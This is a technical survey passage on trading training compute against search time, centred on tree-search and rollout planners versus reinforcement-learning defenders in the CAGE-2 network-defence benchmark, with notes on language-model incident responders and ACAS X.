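Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's slopes come from a handful of points on charts, and that better reinforcement learning methods can make the slope much steeper. It also reports that the search needed for a fixed result keeps falling. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. That December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Any exchange rate between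 training and search for language models is therefore likely to go out of date quickly as training methods change.

### Training with the search budget in mind

Most of these studies measure how much search to add to a finished model. Designers who know the search budget before training can choose a different model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, compared language models under fixed budgets for training and for each answer. The usual practice is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which under their training budget gave a model of about 455 million parameters. The answer budget allowed that model two attempts at each question. It allowed 27 attempts for a model of 37 million parameters trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, at least one attempt was right 49.9% of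 the time for the small model and 27.3% for the larger one.

The small model won on most of the eight tasks, and the winner was always smaller than the usual recipe recommends. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The score counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect checker. A planner with an accurate simulator can similarly test many guesses that each take little compute, so the result supports giving it a small, well-trained evaluator when it has time for many simulations.

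Training can also limit how much search adds. *Parcae* (2026) studies language models that pass their input through the same layers several times, so a user can increase computation by adding passes. The gains from extra passes leveled off at about the number used in training, even when the tests allowed twice as many.

In board games, Elo rises smoothly with training compute, which makes it possible to measure an exchange rate between training and search. For a planner with no opponent, the value of training is hard to predict. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that earlier work on single agents had trouble forecasting average reward at larger training budgets because it doesn't rise smoothly. A driver's travel time and a network defender's penalty score are rewards of this kind, so a rate measured in Hex can't be used to predict how many hours of training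 would replace a given number of seconds of search for these planners.

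## How a network defender searches when it cannot see the attacker

The most detailed measurements of how much search time improves network defence come from CAGE-2. A planner there needs a belief about which machines the intruder controls and a search tree that accounts for what the defender will learn later. POMCP uses the same simulations for both.

### POMCP

In POMCP, which Silver and Veness describe in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, each simulation starts from a particle drawn from the current belief and chooses actions by the UCT rule in a tree that branches on actions and observations. Each node stores a visit count, an average reward and a set of particles, and the planner adds the simulated state to that set at every node it passes through. Once a simulation leaves the tree, the planner picks actions at random until discounting makes further rewards negligible.

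During a simulation, the sampled state determines the observations but does not influence the choice of action. If it did, the planner would act as though it could see the intruder and would assign no value to actions that only gather information. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the intruder has root access to a server, and that ignoring the intruder in that case would lose 5 points in the long run. Ignoring the risk then loses 1.5 points on average, while restoring the server immediately loses 1 point. If the defender analyses the server first, then 30% of the time it finds root access and loses 2 points, one for leaving the intruder in place for another step and one for restoring the server. The average loss is 0.6 points. The search finds this better plan because its tree has separate branches for "found root access" and "found nothing", with different best actions below them.

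When time runs out, the planner takes the action with the highest average and waits for the real observation. The node for that action and observation becomes the new root, its particle set becomes the new belief, and the planner discards the rest of the tree. In an illustration by Silver and Veness with 50 possible states, the planner ran nine simulations. Six of them tried the better action, and three of those six produced the observation that then arrived. Those three simulations had reached states 27, 36 and 44, which make up the whole belief for the next decision.

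In one test with 247,808 states, a robot explored a grid with 11 rocks and had to find out which were worth sampling. With 4 seconds of search per action, POMCP did as well as the SARSOP solver after 1,000 seconds of offline computation. With one second per action, it averaged 20.0 points, and a planner that ran random simulations without a tree averaged 8.7. In a version of the game Battleship with about $10^{18}$ states, the tree helped only a little, because the actions had similar values and the results of single simulations varied widely. Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second. The slow network simulator in the earlier illustration allowed 100 simulations.

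### Updating a belief with ten particles

If too few simulations match the real observation, the planner has to make more particles. It draws a particle from the old belief, simulates the action the defender took, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation equals the real one. It repeats this until it has enough particles.

Suppose a defender tracks a single server with ten particles. In seven of them the server is clean, in two the intruder has a foothold with ordinary user rights, and in one it has root. At each step the intruder has a 20% chance of gaining a foothold on a clean server and a 50% chance of turning a foothold into root. The detection system raises an alert 10% of the time when the server is clean and 50% of the time when it isn't. The defender does nothing for one step, and an alert arrives.

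| Server | Particles before | Expected number after the intruder's move | Chance of an alert | Expected number that match | Share of the new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7 | 5.6 | 10% | 0.56 | 20% |
| Foothold | 2 | 2.4 | 50% | 1.20 | 43% |
| Root | 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.00 | 36% |

One alert raises the chance of an intrusion from 30% to 80%. Only 27.6% of simulated steps match the alert, so the planner needs about 36 steps to collect ten new particles.

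This method becomes slow when the real observation is rare. If an observation has a probability of one in 10,000, collecting 1,000 particles takes about ten million simulated steps, or nearly three hours at 1,000 steps a second. The method fails when no particle could have produced the observation. If the true chance that the intruder has root access is 5%, a set of ten independent particles will contain no particle with root access about 60% of the time. If the defender then analyses the server and finds the intruder with root, no simulated step will match and the update never finishes. A set of 1,000 particles almost always includes a state with a 5% chance, but about 37% of the time it will not include a state with a chance of one in a thousand.

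Silver and Veness call this particle deprivation and warn that it can occur in long episodes. On their larger problems, they added one new particle for every 16 simulations by altering existing ones, for instance by swapping two ships of different sizes in Battleship. A network defender could similarly move the intruder's foothold in a particle to a neighbouring machine and keep the result if it fits the latest alert.

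Le and Stadler also update their belief by discarding simulated steps that don't match the real observation. Hammar and colleagues instead move each of their planner's 1,000 particles forward one step, then draw 1,000 times from the results, weighting each particle by the probability that its state would produce the real observation. If the ten particles in the example became six clean, two with a foothold and two with root, the total weights of the three groups would be 0.6, 1 and 1, and each draw would give a clean server 23% of the time. The amount of computation is the same however rare the observation is, but the planner has to know the observation probabilities, which a plain simulator doesn't supply. A surprising alert also leaves many copies of a few states. If only three of the 1,000 particles could have produced it, all with equal probability, the new belief holds about 333 copies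 of each.

### Earlier planners for network defence

Researchers had applied POMDPs to network defence before CAGE-2. Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis (2015), in *Optimal Defense Policies for Partially Observable Spreading Processes on Bayesian Attack Graphs*, modelled how an intruder combines weaknesses to spread through a network, and worked out optimal countermeasures for a defender who sees only part of this. They turned to larger networks in *A POMDP Approach to the Dynamic Defense of Large-Scale Cyber Networks* (2018). Le and Stadler describe these earlier scenarios as much simpler than CAGE-2, with far fewer states. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, credit Miehling's group, and a 2014 response system by Zonouz and colleagues, with using tree search to contain attacks, whereas the 2024 paper that introduced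 the CAGE-2 planner had reported no earlier use of tree search to find defence strategies.

Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, built an anytime planner at the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation. They avoided POMCP because of its extremely poor worst case and chose DESPOT instead. DESPOT samples a limited number of random scenarios and builds a tree with every action but only the observations that occur in those scenarios. With 500 scenarios, no action can lead to more than 500 observation branches. DESPOT computes upper and lower bounds on each branch's value and drops branches that the bounds show cannot be best. For a small test network, they took the upper bound from a defender with perfect sensors and the lower bound from one with useless sensors that resets everything.

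That network had four machines, two of them stepping stones to the two targets. The defender was penalized 800 points for losing a target and 30 for resetting a stepping stone, and earned 10 for each step without a loss. Even here the best policies were complicated, and some needed more than 100,000 decision points. False alarms cause the difficulty. Suppose the sensors raise a false alarm 10% of the time but never miss an intrusion, and the attacker moves in only one step out of ten. A first alert on one stepping stone is then right about a third of the time. Waiting one more step risks 0.345 × 0.1 × 800, or about 28 points, which is almost the 30-point penalty for a reset. The best choice can therefore depend on several steps of alerts, and the optimal policy that Booker and Musman computed for similar conditions contains a long chain of decisions about possible false alarms.

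They then gave the planner a small file-sharing system in which an attacker uses stolen login details to reach a server. When the planner could only restore machines, it restored the server, but the attacker could come back. When it could also disable user accounts, it disabled the stolen one and ended the attack. The planner's responses in these cases were sensible, but Booker and Musman did not report scores for different search times.

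### One decision by C-POMCP

Hammar and colleagues named their CAGE-2 planner C-POMCP, short for causal POMCP. At each step it updates its belief as described above, removes actions that cannot be worth taking, searches the remaining tree for a set time, and returns the action with the highest average value.

The pruning relies on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In CAGE-2, arrows run from the intruder's action to the state of the machine it attacks, and from there to the defender's penalty. Another arrow runs from a decoy to the machine's state, because an exploit aimed at a decoy fails. If no path leads from an action to any future reward, the planner can ignore that action. For example, it can ignore analysing a machine near the end of an episode, when the defender has no time left to use the result.

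Finding every removable action exactly is at least as hard as solving the original planning problem, so Hammar and colleagues use a shortcut. They consider only two consecutive time steps, drop variables whose values the belief already determines, and assume that a simple fixed policy makes all later decisions. For CAGE-2 this produces three rules. The planner never starts a decoy that is already running. It never removes malware from or restores a machine that is clean according to the belief. It never analyses or places a decoy on a machine that is compromised according to the belief.

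Suppose that in every particle the intruder holds two machines, its permanent foothold and one server, and no decoys are running. On each of the 11 clean machines, the planner may analyse or start one of eight decoys. On each of the two compromised machines, it may remove malware or restore. Adding the two actions that apply to no single machine leaves 105 of the 145 actions. If all the decoys were running, 17 would remain. The savings multiply with depth, so halving the choices at each of four levels would shrink the tree by 94%. Hammar and colleagues measured a reduction of 90 to 95%. They took their list of actions from an earlier trained defender, so their planner may have started with fewer than 145.

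Silver and Veness had also used knowledge of the problem to narrow the search, but they kept every action in the tree. They gave preferred actions a high starting value and ten imaginary visits. In a version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts, this raised the average score from 260 to more than 300. C-POMCP deletes the actions it rules out, so its search cannot recover from a wrong belief. If deprivation has left only particles in which a server is clean, the search cannot try restoring that server, however long it runs. The rules also forbid analysing a compromised machine, although analysis would show whether the intruder has root and so whether removal can still work.

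The tree search then compares the actions that remain. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 particles give the intruder root on the compromised server, and 600 give it only user rights. Restoring the server loses 1 point. Removing the malware loses no points itself and works in the 600 cases, but in the other 400 the intruder stays. If the defender takes three steps to notice and then restores the server, it loses 4 points in each of those cases, for an average loss of 1.6 over all 1,000. Restoring is therefore better, as it is whenever the chance of root is above 25%. The planner estimates these averages by running simulations from random particles, and its estimates settle near −1.6 for removal and −1 for restoring. With only four simulations of removal, there is a 13% chance that none starts with a rooted server, and the planner then estimates that removal loses nothing.

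In the published settings, a simulation that leaves the tree runs for four more steps with the defender doing nothing, and the planner counts everything after that as zero. (The 2025 paper by Hammar and colleagues, which reprints the scores, lists the default policy as random instead.) Under Le and Stadler's transition rules, an unopposed intruder needs 15 actions to disrupt the operational server: four to take root on a user machine, three for a first server, one to survey that segment, three for a second server, and four to take the operational server and stop its service. At the start of an episode, a simulation that leaves the tree after three steps ends eight steps before the 10-point penalty. It still reaches the smaller penalties for a rooted user machine and a rooted server, and these probably give the search most of its early guidance.

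### Scores by seconds of search

Hammar and colleagues ran C-POMCP and plain POMCP at seven search times. Both used the same settings, but plain POMCP did no pruning. The table gives average scores and standard deviations against two intruders. The B-line intruder heads straight for the operational server, and the Meander intruder takes over each segment in turn.

| Seconds per decision | C-POMCP, B-line, 100 steps | POMCP, B-line, 100 steps | C-POMCP, Meander, 30 steps |
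|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −25.05 ± 3.02 | −38.71 ± 1.99 | −5.73 ± 0.08 |
| 0.1 | −21.28 ± 0.72 | −38.02 ± 0.53 | −5.62 ± 0.14 |
| 0.5 | −18.08 ± 1.32 | −34.92 ± 0.96 | −5.61 ± 0.02 |
| 1 | −17.42 ± 1.08 | −34.50 ± 0.65 | −5.52 ± 0.16 |
| 5 | −13.23 ± 0.43 | −33.06 ± 0.21 | −5.65 ± 0.11 |
| 15 | −12.98 ± 1.55 | −30.88 ± 1.41 | −5.66 ± 0.11 |
| 30 | −13.32 ± 0.18 | −29.51 ± 2.00 | −5.70 ± 0.09 |

Against B-line over 100 steps, C-POMCP scored 11.8 points higher with 5 seconds of search per decision than with 0.05, a gain slightly larger than the penalty for one disruption of the operational server. Longer searches brought no measurable gain, so a defender with these settings could stop at 5 seconds. An episode would then take about 8 minutes of search, compared with 50 minutes at 30 seconds per decision.

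POMCP kept improving, but by only about 1 point for each doubling of search time. At that rate, it would need about four weeks per decision to match what C-POMCP reached in 5 seconds. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows how little extra time helps when the tree is too wide. Over 100 steps against Meander, C-POMCP scored −18.29 with 0.05 seconds of search, while POMCP scored −44.27 with 30 seconds.

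Hammar and colleagues write that the gap between the two planners narrows as search time grows, as one would expect if both approach the same answer. This holds in most of their tests, but over 100 steps against B-line the gap was 13.7 points at 0.05 seconds and 16.2 at 30 seconds, so there is little sign of the two converging at these budgets.

In the last column, against Meander over 30 steps, 600 times as much search improved C-POMCP's score by only 0.03 points, and its best result came at 1 second. The planner had not found the best possible defence, since Le and Stadler's trained defender did better in the same setting, averaging −4.22. Something that extra simulations can't fix probably holds the score down, such as the pruning rules or the four idle steps at the end of each simulation. POMCP, which has the same short simulations but no pruning, improved from −9.50 to −6.92 in this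 test but was still behind.

### How far to trust the curves

Each score is an average over three random seeds, and Hammar and colleagues acknowledge that not all the differences are statistically significant. The improvement from 1 to 5 seconds against B-line is too large to be chance, but the difference between 0.5 and 1 second could easily be chance, and so could the order of the last three rows. C-POMCP at 0.05 seconds beat POMCP at 30 seconds against B-line by 4.5 points, but even that result is uncertain because the standard deviations are 3.0 and 2.0. The 2025 reprint attributes the same standard deviations to 1,000 evaluations. The deviations must describe averages over many episodes, because Le and Stadler found that the score of a single 100-step episode varies by 3 to 4 points.

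All the times come from one type of processor, and a faster machine or simulator would shift the whole curve to the left. Hammar and colleagues chose the planner's settings by random search, and other settings might change the curve's shape.

The network is simulated too, and Hammar and colleagues based the planner's model on the benchmark's own source code, so the intruder in the model behaves much like the one the defender faces. On a real network the model would be wrong in places, and longer searches could then make the planner favor a bad action more strongly, as happened with MoGo in capturing races.

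The 2025 paper by Hammar and colleagues includes a test in which the decoys stop working from step 20 onwards, as if the intruder had learned to recognise them. Against B-line over 100 steps, C-POMCP's score rose from −61.1 with 0.05 seconds of search to −41.6 with 5 seconds and −38.7 with 30 seconds, so it may still have been improving at the longest search time. POMCP levelled off at about −53 after 1 to 5 seconds. C-POMCP led by about 6 points at 0.05 seconds, roughly one standard deviation, but the two planners were level at 0.1 seconds. Its lead then grew from 4 points at 0.5 seconds to 9 at 1 second and 14 at 30 seconds. A 5-second budget chosen from the first test might be too short for this one.

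Moving C-POMCP to another network requires a new simulator, and someone also has to supply the causal graph and work out which actions it rules out. Without the graph and those exclusions, the planner is plain POMCP, whose scores are in the table's middle column. The 2025 paper describes C-POMCP as tailored to CAGE-2. C-POMCP could not run directly on that paper's own testbed, a group of identical servers that the defender restarts when it suspects an intrusion.

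## Network defenders trained in advance and network defenders that search

CARDIFF-PPO, the trained defender that led the CAGE-2 leaderboard, comes from a team at Cardiff University. It consists of two neural networks, one trained against the B-line intruder and one against Meander, and a simple rule that decides which of them acts. Both learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The program plays a batch of episodes, then makes the actions that led to better results than expected more likely. PPO limits each change so that one batch of lucky results can't change the policy drastically. With the usual limit of 20%, raising an action's probability from 10% to beyond 12% in a single update doesn't improve the training objective any further.

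Hammar and colleagues compared this defender with their planner, C-POMCP, which was not trained in advance. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations for the two main settings.

| Intruder and episode length | CARDIFF-PPO (2,000 min of training, $10^{-4}$ s per decision) | C-POMCP, 5 s per decision | C-POMCP, 15 s per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line, 30 steps | −3.57 ± 0.06 | −3.50 | −3.37 ± 0.08 |
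| B-line, 50 steps | −6.44 ± 0.16 | −6.52 | −6.57 ± 0.38 |
| B-line, 100 steps | −13.69 ± 0.53 | −13.23 | −12.98 ± 1.55 |
| Meander, 30 steps | −5.69 ± 1.68 | −5.65 | −5.66 ± 0.11 |
| Meander, 50 steps | −9.23 ± 2.87 | −8.46 | −8.57 ± 0.13 |
| Meander, 100 steps | −17.16 ± 4.41 | −16.46 | −15.87 ± 0.67 |

With 15 seconds of search, the planner scores higher than the trained defender in five of the six settings, but the largest gap is 1.3 points, little more than the penalty for restoring one machine. The two are about equally good on this network, although the planner takes 150,000 times as long to choose an action.

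### When the network changes

Hammar and colleagues then randomly rearranged the user machines and the servers at the start of each episode. Over 100 steps against B-line, CARDIFF-PPO's score fell from −13.69 to −429 ± 167. C-POMCP scored −13.32 ± 0.18 with 30 seconds of search, and plain POMCP scored −29.51 ± 2.00.

Both planners' averages and standard deviations match their results on the original network to the second decimal. Independent sets of random episodes would almost never agree so closely. Either the figures come from the earlier runs, or the new runs used the same random seeds and the rearrangement changed only the machines' labels. The test is therefore strong evidence that CARDIFF-PPO is fragile, but weaker evidence about the planners. A planner also needs a simulator of the new layout, whereas CARDIFF-PPO had to handle a layout that was not in its training.

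Such a policy is fragile because it identifies each machine by its position in the input. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) notes that the highest-scoring entries in the CAGE competitions used ordinary neural networks, which take a fixed list of numbers. If the seventh group of numbers described a certain server throughout training, the policy treats whatever appears there as that server. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a defender with a fixed input order and then shuffled the order of the machines. After the shuffle, it scored −1,951, hardly better than the −1,999 from choosing actions at random.

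A different intruder can do similar damage. King and colleagues slowed both scripted intruders by giving them a 50% chance of skipping each turn. In the worst case, CARDIFF-PPO lost about 21 times as many points as usual, because its rule misclassified the slowed Meander as B-line and selected the wrong network. Hammar and colleagues didn't test C-POMCP against slowed intruders, but its simulator also assumes a particular script, so it might also do worse against them.

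### The break-even point

At 15 seconds per decision, a 100-step episode takes 25 minutes of search, so 80 episodes use as much computing time as CARDIFF-PPO's 2,000 minutes of training. The number of episodes needed to match the training time depends on the length of the search and on the training time itself, which Hammar and colleagues put at 300 minutes in their 2025 paper.

| Search per decision | Search per 100-step episode | Episodes that equal 2,000 min of training | Episodes that equal 300 min of training |
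|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 8.3 min | 240 | 36 |
| 15 s | 25 min | 80 | 12 |
| 30 s | 50 min | 40 | 6 |

These figures count a minute of training and a minute of search equally, but the two may use different amounts of compute if they ran on different hardware.

The 2024 paper describes C-POMCP as two orders of magnitude more efficient in computing time than CARDIFF-PPO. That claim is based on a per-minute version of cumulative regret, which includes all of CARDIFF-PPO's training time but leaves out the searches C-POMCP must repeat at every later step.

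The claim is about right for a defender that plays one 100-step episode, since 2,000 minutes of training is 80 times the 25 minutes of search. After 80 episodes the planner has used as much compute as the training run, and after 8,000 it has used 100 times as much. Each entry in the original competition made 540,000 decisions. At 15 seconds per decision, C-POMCP would need 94 days to complete that evaluation, while CARDIFF-PPO would need 54 seconds after its training.

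Search compares better with advance training when the network keeps changing, because each change can require a new training run. In the physical testbed described below, where a step lasts 30 seconds, a planner that searched for 15 seconds in every step would accumulate 2,000 minutes of search in 2.8 days. If the network changed more often than that and each change required retraining from scratch, search would use less compute. A planner that searched only after an alert would take longer to reach the same total.

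### Better training

Le and Stadler responded to the planner with a better trained defender, BF-PPO. CARDIFF-PPO decides from the latest observation, while BF-PPO uses particles to update a belief at every step, draws one particle at random, and gives it to a neural network as if it were the true state. If 30% of the particles show an intruder on a server, the network's input shows one 30% of the time. A single particle omits much of the belief, but it still carries information from earlier alerts that the latest observation lacks.

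Against B-line, BF-PPO lost 3.42, 6.24 and 12.82 points over 30, 50 and 100 steps, about the same as CARDIFF-PPO. Against Meander, it lost 4.22, 6.92 and 11.56 points, much less than CARDIFF-PPO's published losses of 5.64, 8.69 and 16.60. It also beat C-POMCP against Meander at every published search time, by more than 4 points over 100 steps. However, Le and Stadler trained a separate policy against each intruder, so BF-PPO did not have to identify the intruder.

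BF-PPO reportedly also needs less training than CARDIFF-PPO, but this is measured in episodes, and fewer episodes don't necessarily mean fewer hours. Each run had 400 rounds of 100 episodes with 100 steps each, or 4 million decisions. BF-PPO's scores levelled off within that budget, while CARDIFF-PPO's were still rising at the end. But BF-PPO refreshes its particles at every decision, and each new particle takes at least one simulated step. With 100 particles, training would take at least 400 million simulated steps, or 4.6 days at 1,000 steps a second. A faster simulator or parallel runs would cut this time. BF-PPO also has to refresh its particles during use, so it can't answer as quickly as CARDIFF-PPO.

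BF-PPO's input is still a fixed list of machines, so it probably wouldn't work if the layout changed either. King and colleagues removed this weakness by giving the policy a graph, with a node for each machine and a link between machines that communicate. The policy uses the same formula for every machine to compute a summary from the machine's own features and those of its neighbours, then scores each possible action on each machine. Because no machine has a fixed place in the input, the policy can handle reordered machines or an extra one without retraining.

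On the standard CAGE-2 network, the best version that can handle new layouts scored a total of −60.1 over the six settings, compared with −54.6 for CARDIFF-PPO. Shuffling every machine changed its score by less than 2%. Adding or removing one machine usually made little difference to the score, but adding eight user machines lowered it noticeably. On another simulator, Yawning Titan, a policy trained on a single network of 40 machines scored 0.996 (1 is perfect) on 50 new networks, but a policy trained and tested on networks of 20 machines scored only 0.56.

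Other designs lead to similar results. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) treats the network as a collection of separate items instead of a graph. Its policies worked about as well on networks of unseen sizes as policies trained on those sizes. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), Dudman trained one agent and deployed copies of it on network segments of different sizes and layouts. Dudman used CAGE-4, a later benchmark in which five defenders share a larger network whose layout changes in every episode. King and colleagues' graph policy finished fifth in the CAGE-4 competition, behind four entries that used hand-written rules.

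### Search used only during training

Search can also improve training. In *ACDZero*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a graph policy for CAGE-4 this way. Before each action during training, the program ran 16 simulations inside a learned model of the network, much as MuZero does in games. The policy then learned to imitate the actions the search visited most. Once trained, it runs without search, at the speed of a neural network.

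ACDZero lost 150.0 points per 500-step episode, compared with 193.7 for a graph-based defender that had finished fifth in the competition. The intruder disrupted a service 1.28 times per episode against ACDZero, compared with 2.45 times against the graph-based defender. A version that kept the search but didn't train the policy to imitate it lost 175.2 points. The reported improvement of 29.2% is the difference between the two defenders' losses divided by ACDZero's loss. As a share of the graph-based defender's loss, the reduction is 22.5%.

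Training ACDZero takes nearly twice as much computation as training the graph-based defender. Each step takes 2.5 times as much, but ACDZero settles after 30,000 episodes and the graph-based defender after 40,000. Li and colleagues also call the total training time comparable because ACDZero needs fewer episodes. The extra computation is modest for a defender that then needs no search in use. Li and colleagues did not report adding search to the finished policy, so the results don't show how much a few seconds of search per decision would still help.

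### A short training run and a short search

The 2025 paper by Hammar and colleagues combines a policy computed in advance with a short search at each decision. To compute the policy, the method groups the states of CAGE-2 by the intruder's location, its target and the arrangement of decoys, which gives 427,500 groups. It then works backwards through this much smaller problem to find the best action for each group and estimate the future losses. This takes 8.5 minutes. In CAGE-2 the policy acts as though the most probable group were certain.

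The search improves this base policy with a method called rollout. Suppose the driver's base policy is to take the ring road after four o'clock. At half past four, the planner simulates each available turn, following the base policy for the rest of the trip. If crossing the bridge and then following the base policy averages 30 minutes, and the ring road averages 34, the driver crosses the bridge. The planner repeats this at the next junction. If the simulated averages are exact, rollout can't do worse than the base policy, because the planner departs from it only when doing so is at least as good.

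Hammar and colleagues also bound how far the improved policy can be from the best one:

$$\|J_{\tilde\mu} - J^*\| \;\le\; \frac{2\alpha^{\ell}}{1-\alpha}\,\|\tilde J_\mu - J^*\|.$$

Here $J_{\tilde\mu}$ is the expected loss of the improved policy, $J^*$ is the lowest possible expected loss, and $\tilde J_\mu$ is the search's estimate of later losses. The discount factor is $\alpha$, and $\ell$ is the number of steps over which the planner compares all actions before it switches to the base policy. The bound is loose. With $\alpha = 0.99$, it multiplies the error in the estimate by 198 when $\ell = 1$ and by 196 when $\ell = 2$.

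The measured gains are much larger than this suggests. The table shows average losses over 100 steps against B-line, first on the standard benchmark and then in the test where every decoy stops working at step 20.

| Method | Computed in advance | Time per decision | Loss, standard | Loss, decoys fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 8.5 min | 0.01 s | 15.19 | 61.72 |
| Base policy and search | 8.5 min | 0.01 s | 13.32 | 58.23 |
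| Base policy and search | 8.5 min | 0.95 s | 13.24 | 51.87 |
| Base policy and search | 8.5 min | 6.41 s | 13.25 | 39.05 |
| Base policy and search | 8.5 min | 14.80 s | 13.23 | 37.89 |
| C-POMCP | none | 5 s | 13.23 | 41.61 |
| C-POMCP | none | 30 s | 13.32 | 38.71 |
| CARDIFF-PPO | 300 min | 0.01 s | 13.69 | 57.45 |

On the standard benchmark, the combined method needs a hundredth of a second to reach the score that C-POMCP reaches in 5 seconds. The time saved therefore makes up for the 8.5 minutes of preparation after about 100 decisions, or one episode. C-POMCP probably needs more time because its simulations end after a few idle steps and count all later losses as zero, while the combined method uses a stored estimate of them.

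When the decoys fail, the network no longer behaves as it did during training, so the stored policy is out of date and most of the advantage disappears. The combined method then needs 6 to 8 seconds to match what C-POMCP achieves in 30, a speedup of about 4 times instead of 500.

A long training run doesn't guarantee a good defender. In the same tests, after 1,000 minutes of training, standard PPO lost an average of 280 points on the standard benchmark, with a standard deviation of 114. Hammar and colleagues often had to restart PPO with different random seeds before they found a good policy.

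Hammar and colleagues also tried the combined method on their testbed, where the defender can restart any of eight servers running on three physical computers. They ran actual attacks on the testbed for 24,386 steps to measure how many alerts each one causes, and used those counts in the planner's model. The base policy, which took 17 minutes to compute, had an average loss of 106. Adding 0.93 seconds of search cut the loss to 34.6, and 19.3 seconds cut it to 20.1. PPO reached 19.7 after 80 minutes of training, but its results varied far more between runs.

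Then they started background programs on every server, which changed the pattern of alerts. PPO's loss rose to 49.7, while the combined method's was 20.9. The combined method adapted in 19 seconds, and PPO needed more than 30 minutes of further training. The 19 seconds don't include the time a person or program needs to notice the change and update the planner's model. The longest search used almost two-thirds of each 30-second step, leaving about 10 seconds for the restart.

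### Defenders that use language models

The defenders described so far choose from a fixed list of actions, and each needs a simulator or a training environment. A language model can read raw logs and write commands, but it may propose actions that sound plausible and do nothing. Several recent systems use lookahead to catch these errors.

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, built a defender around a single 14-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 example incidents, each with its correct assessment. At each step, the model proposes several actions and, for each one, predicts several times how the recovery would continue until the system is clean. The defender takes the action with the shortest average recovery time. If the next alerts differ from the predicted ones, it updates its estimate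 of the intruder's tactics. On incident logs, it recovered up to 23% faster than the leading general models tested.

In this design the language model is also the simulator, so each simulated step takes a long time. Suppose the defender considers three actions, simulates three recoveries for each, and each recovery takes five more steps. If the model needs 10 seconds to write out a step, one decision takes seven and a half minutes. The ordinary simulator in the earlier examples would compute the same 45 steps in less than a twentieth of a second. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can be slow. It may still be worthwhile during recovery, when one action such as a full scan can take half an hour, but not while an intruder is spreading.

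*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that lookahead time grows in proportion to the number of candidate actions when they are evaluated one after another, but stays nearly constant when each has its own processor. The paper's system acts only if its three candidate actions are consistent enough with one another. Otherwise, it asks for outside feedback, for example from a human expert, and tries again. Before deployment, its designers collected 100 cases in which the model had proposed a useless action, and set the consistency threshold so that at most 5% of such cases would pass.

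Across 25 recorded incidents, this system needed 12.0 actions to recover on average, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models from 2025. Without the lookahead and the feedback, the small model needed 21, so the system's advantage over Gemini came from the planning. The incidents were log files, so no real system had to recover, and the action counts exclude the time needed to choose the actions.

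Two systems from August 2026 split the work between a conventional planner and a language model. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) uses rollout to decide which server to repair first. The language model then writes the commands for that server, and the system tests them on a virtual copy of the network before running them on the real one. The planner simulates an abstract model that computes quickly, so the slow language model only handles the server chosen for repair. On a testbed of five servers and three kinds of attack, recovery actions took 15.1% less time than with leading general models. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) adds a step that infers which sequence of attacks caused the incident, then plans the recovery on that assumption.

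### What runs outside the laboratory

There seems to be no public account of a production network whose defender chooses its responses by tree search or rollout. Gao and colleagues write in their August paper that security staff handle incidents with playbooks, which list the steps for each type of incident. Both of their papers cite an IBM survey in which about 60% of organisations took more than 100 days to recover. Some commercial products act on their own. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can cut off a machine or disable an account when its detection confidence passes a threshold, but it doesn't simulate the consequences. IBM also sells a service that uses a language model to investigate incidents, which Gao and colleagues cite as an early attempt to turn this research into a product.

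ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, is a closer example of a planning system used under a tight deadline. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it, with much of the work done at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to succeed the system that airliners now carry. It warns pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers modelled an encounter as an MDP with a few variables: the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they would be dangerously close horizontally, and the advice already given. They penalised collisions heavily and unnecessary or reversed advice less. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach and stored the expected penalty of each piece of advice in each situation.

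In flight, ACAS X does no search. Once a second, it estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft from noisy sensors, looks up the stored penalties for several likely situations, weights them by probability, and gives the advice with the lowest average penalty. The table for a drone version took about 2 gigabytes, and researchers later compressed it into neural networks of about 3 megabytes. Another advantage of the tables is that engineers can test the same fixed logic in millions of simulated encounters before any aircraft carries it. A planner that relies on random simulations may give different advice when the processor is busy.

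This approach suits aircraft better than networks. All aircraft obey the same physics, so one table serves every flight, while each computer network has its own layout and keeps changing. An encounter can be described with a few variables, whereas CAGE-2 has around $10^{39}$ states. The averaging also has a weakness, because the stored penalties are calculated as if the true situation will be visible from the next second on. That does little harm when radar updates every second, but a network defender that averaged in the same way would assign no value to analysing a machine.

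### How fast intruders move

An intruder's speed limits how long a network defender can search. The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access to a network and its first move to another machine. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest case took 27 seconds.

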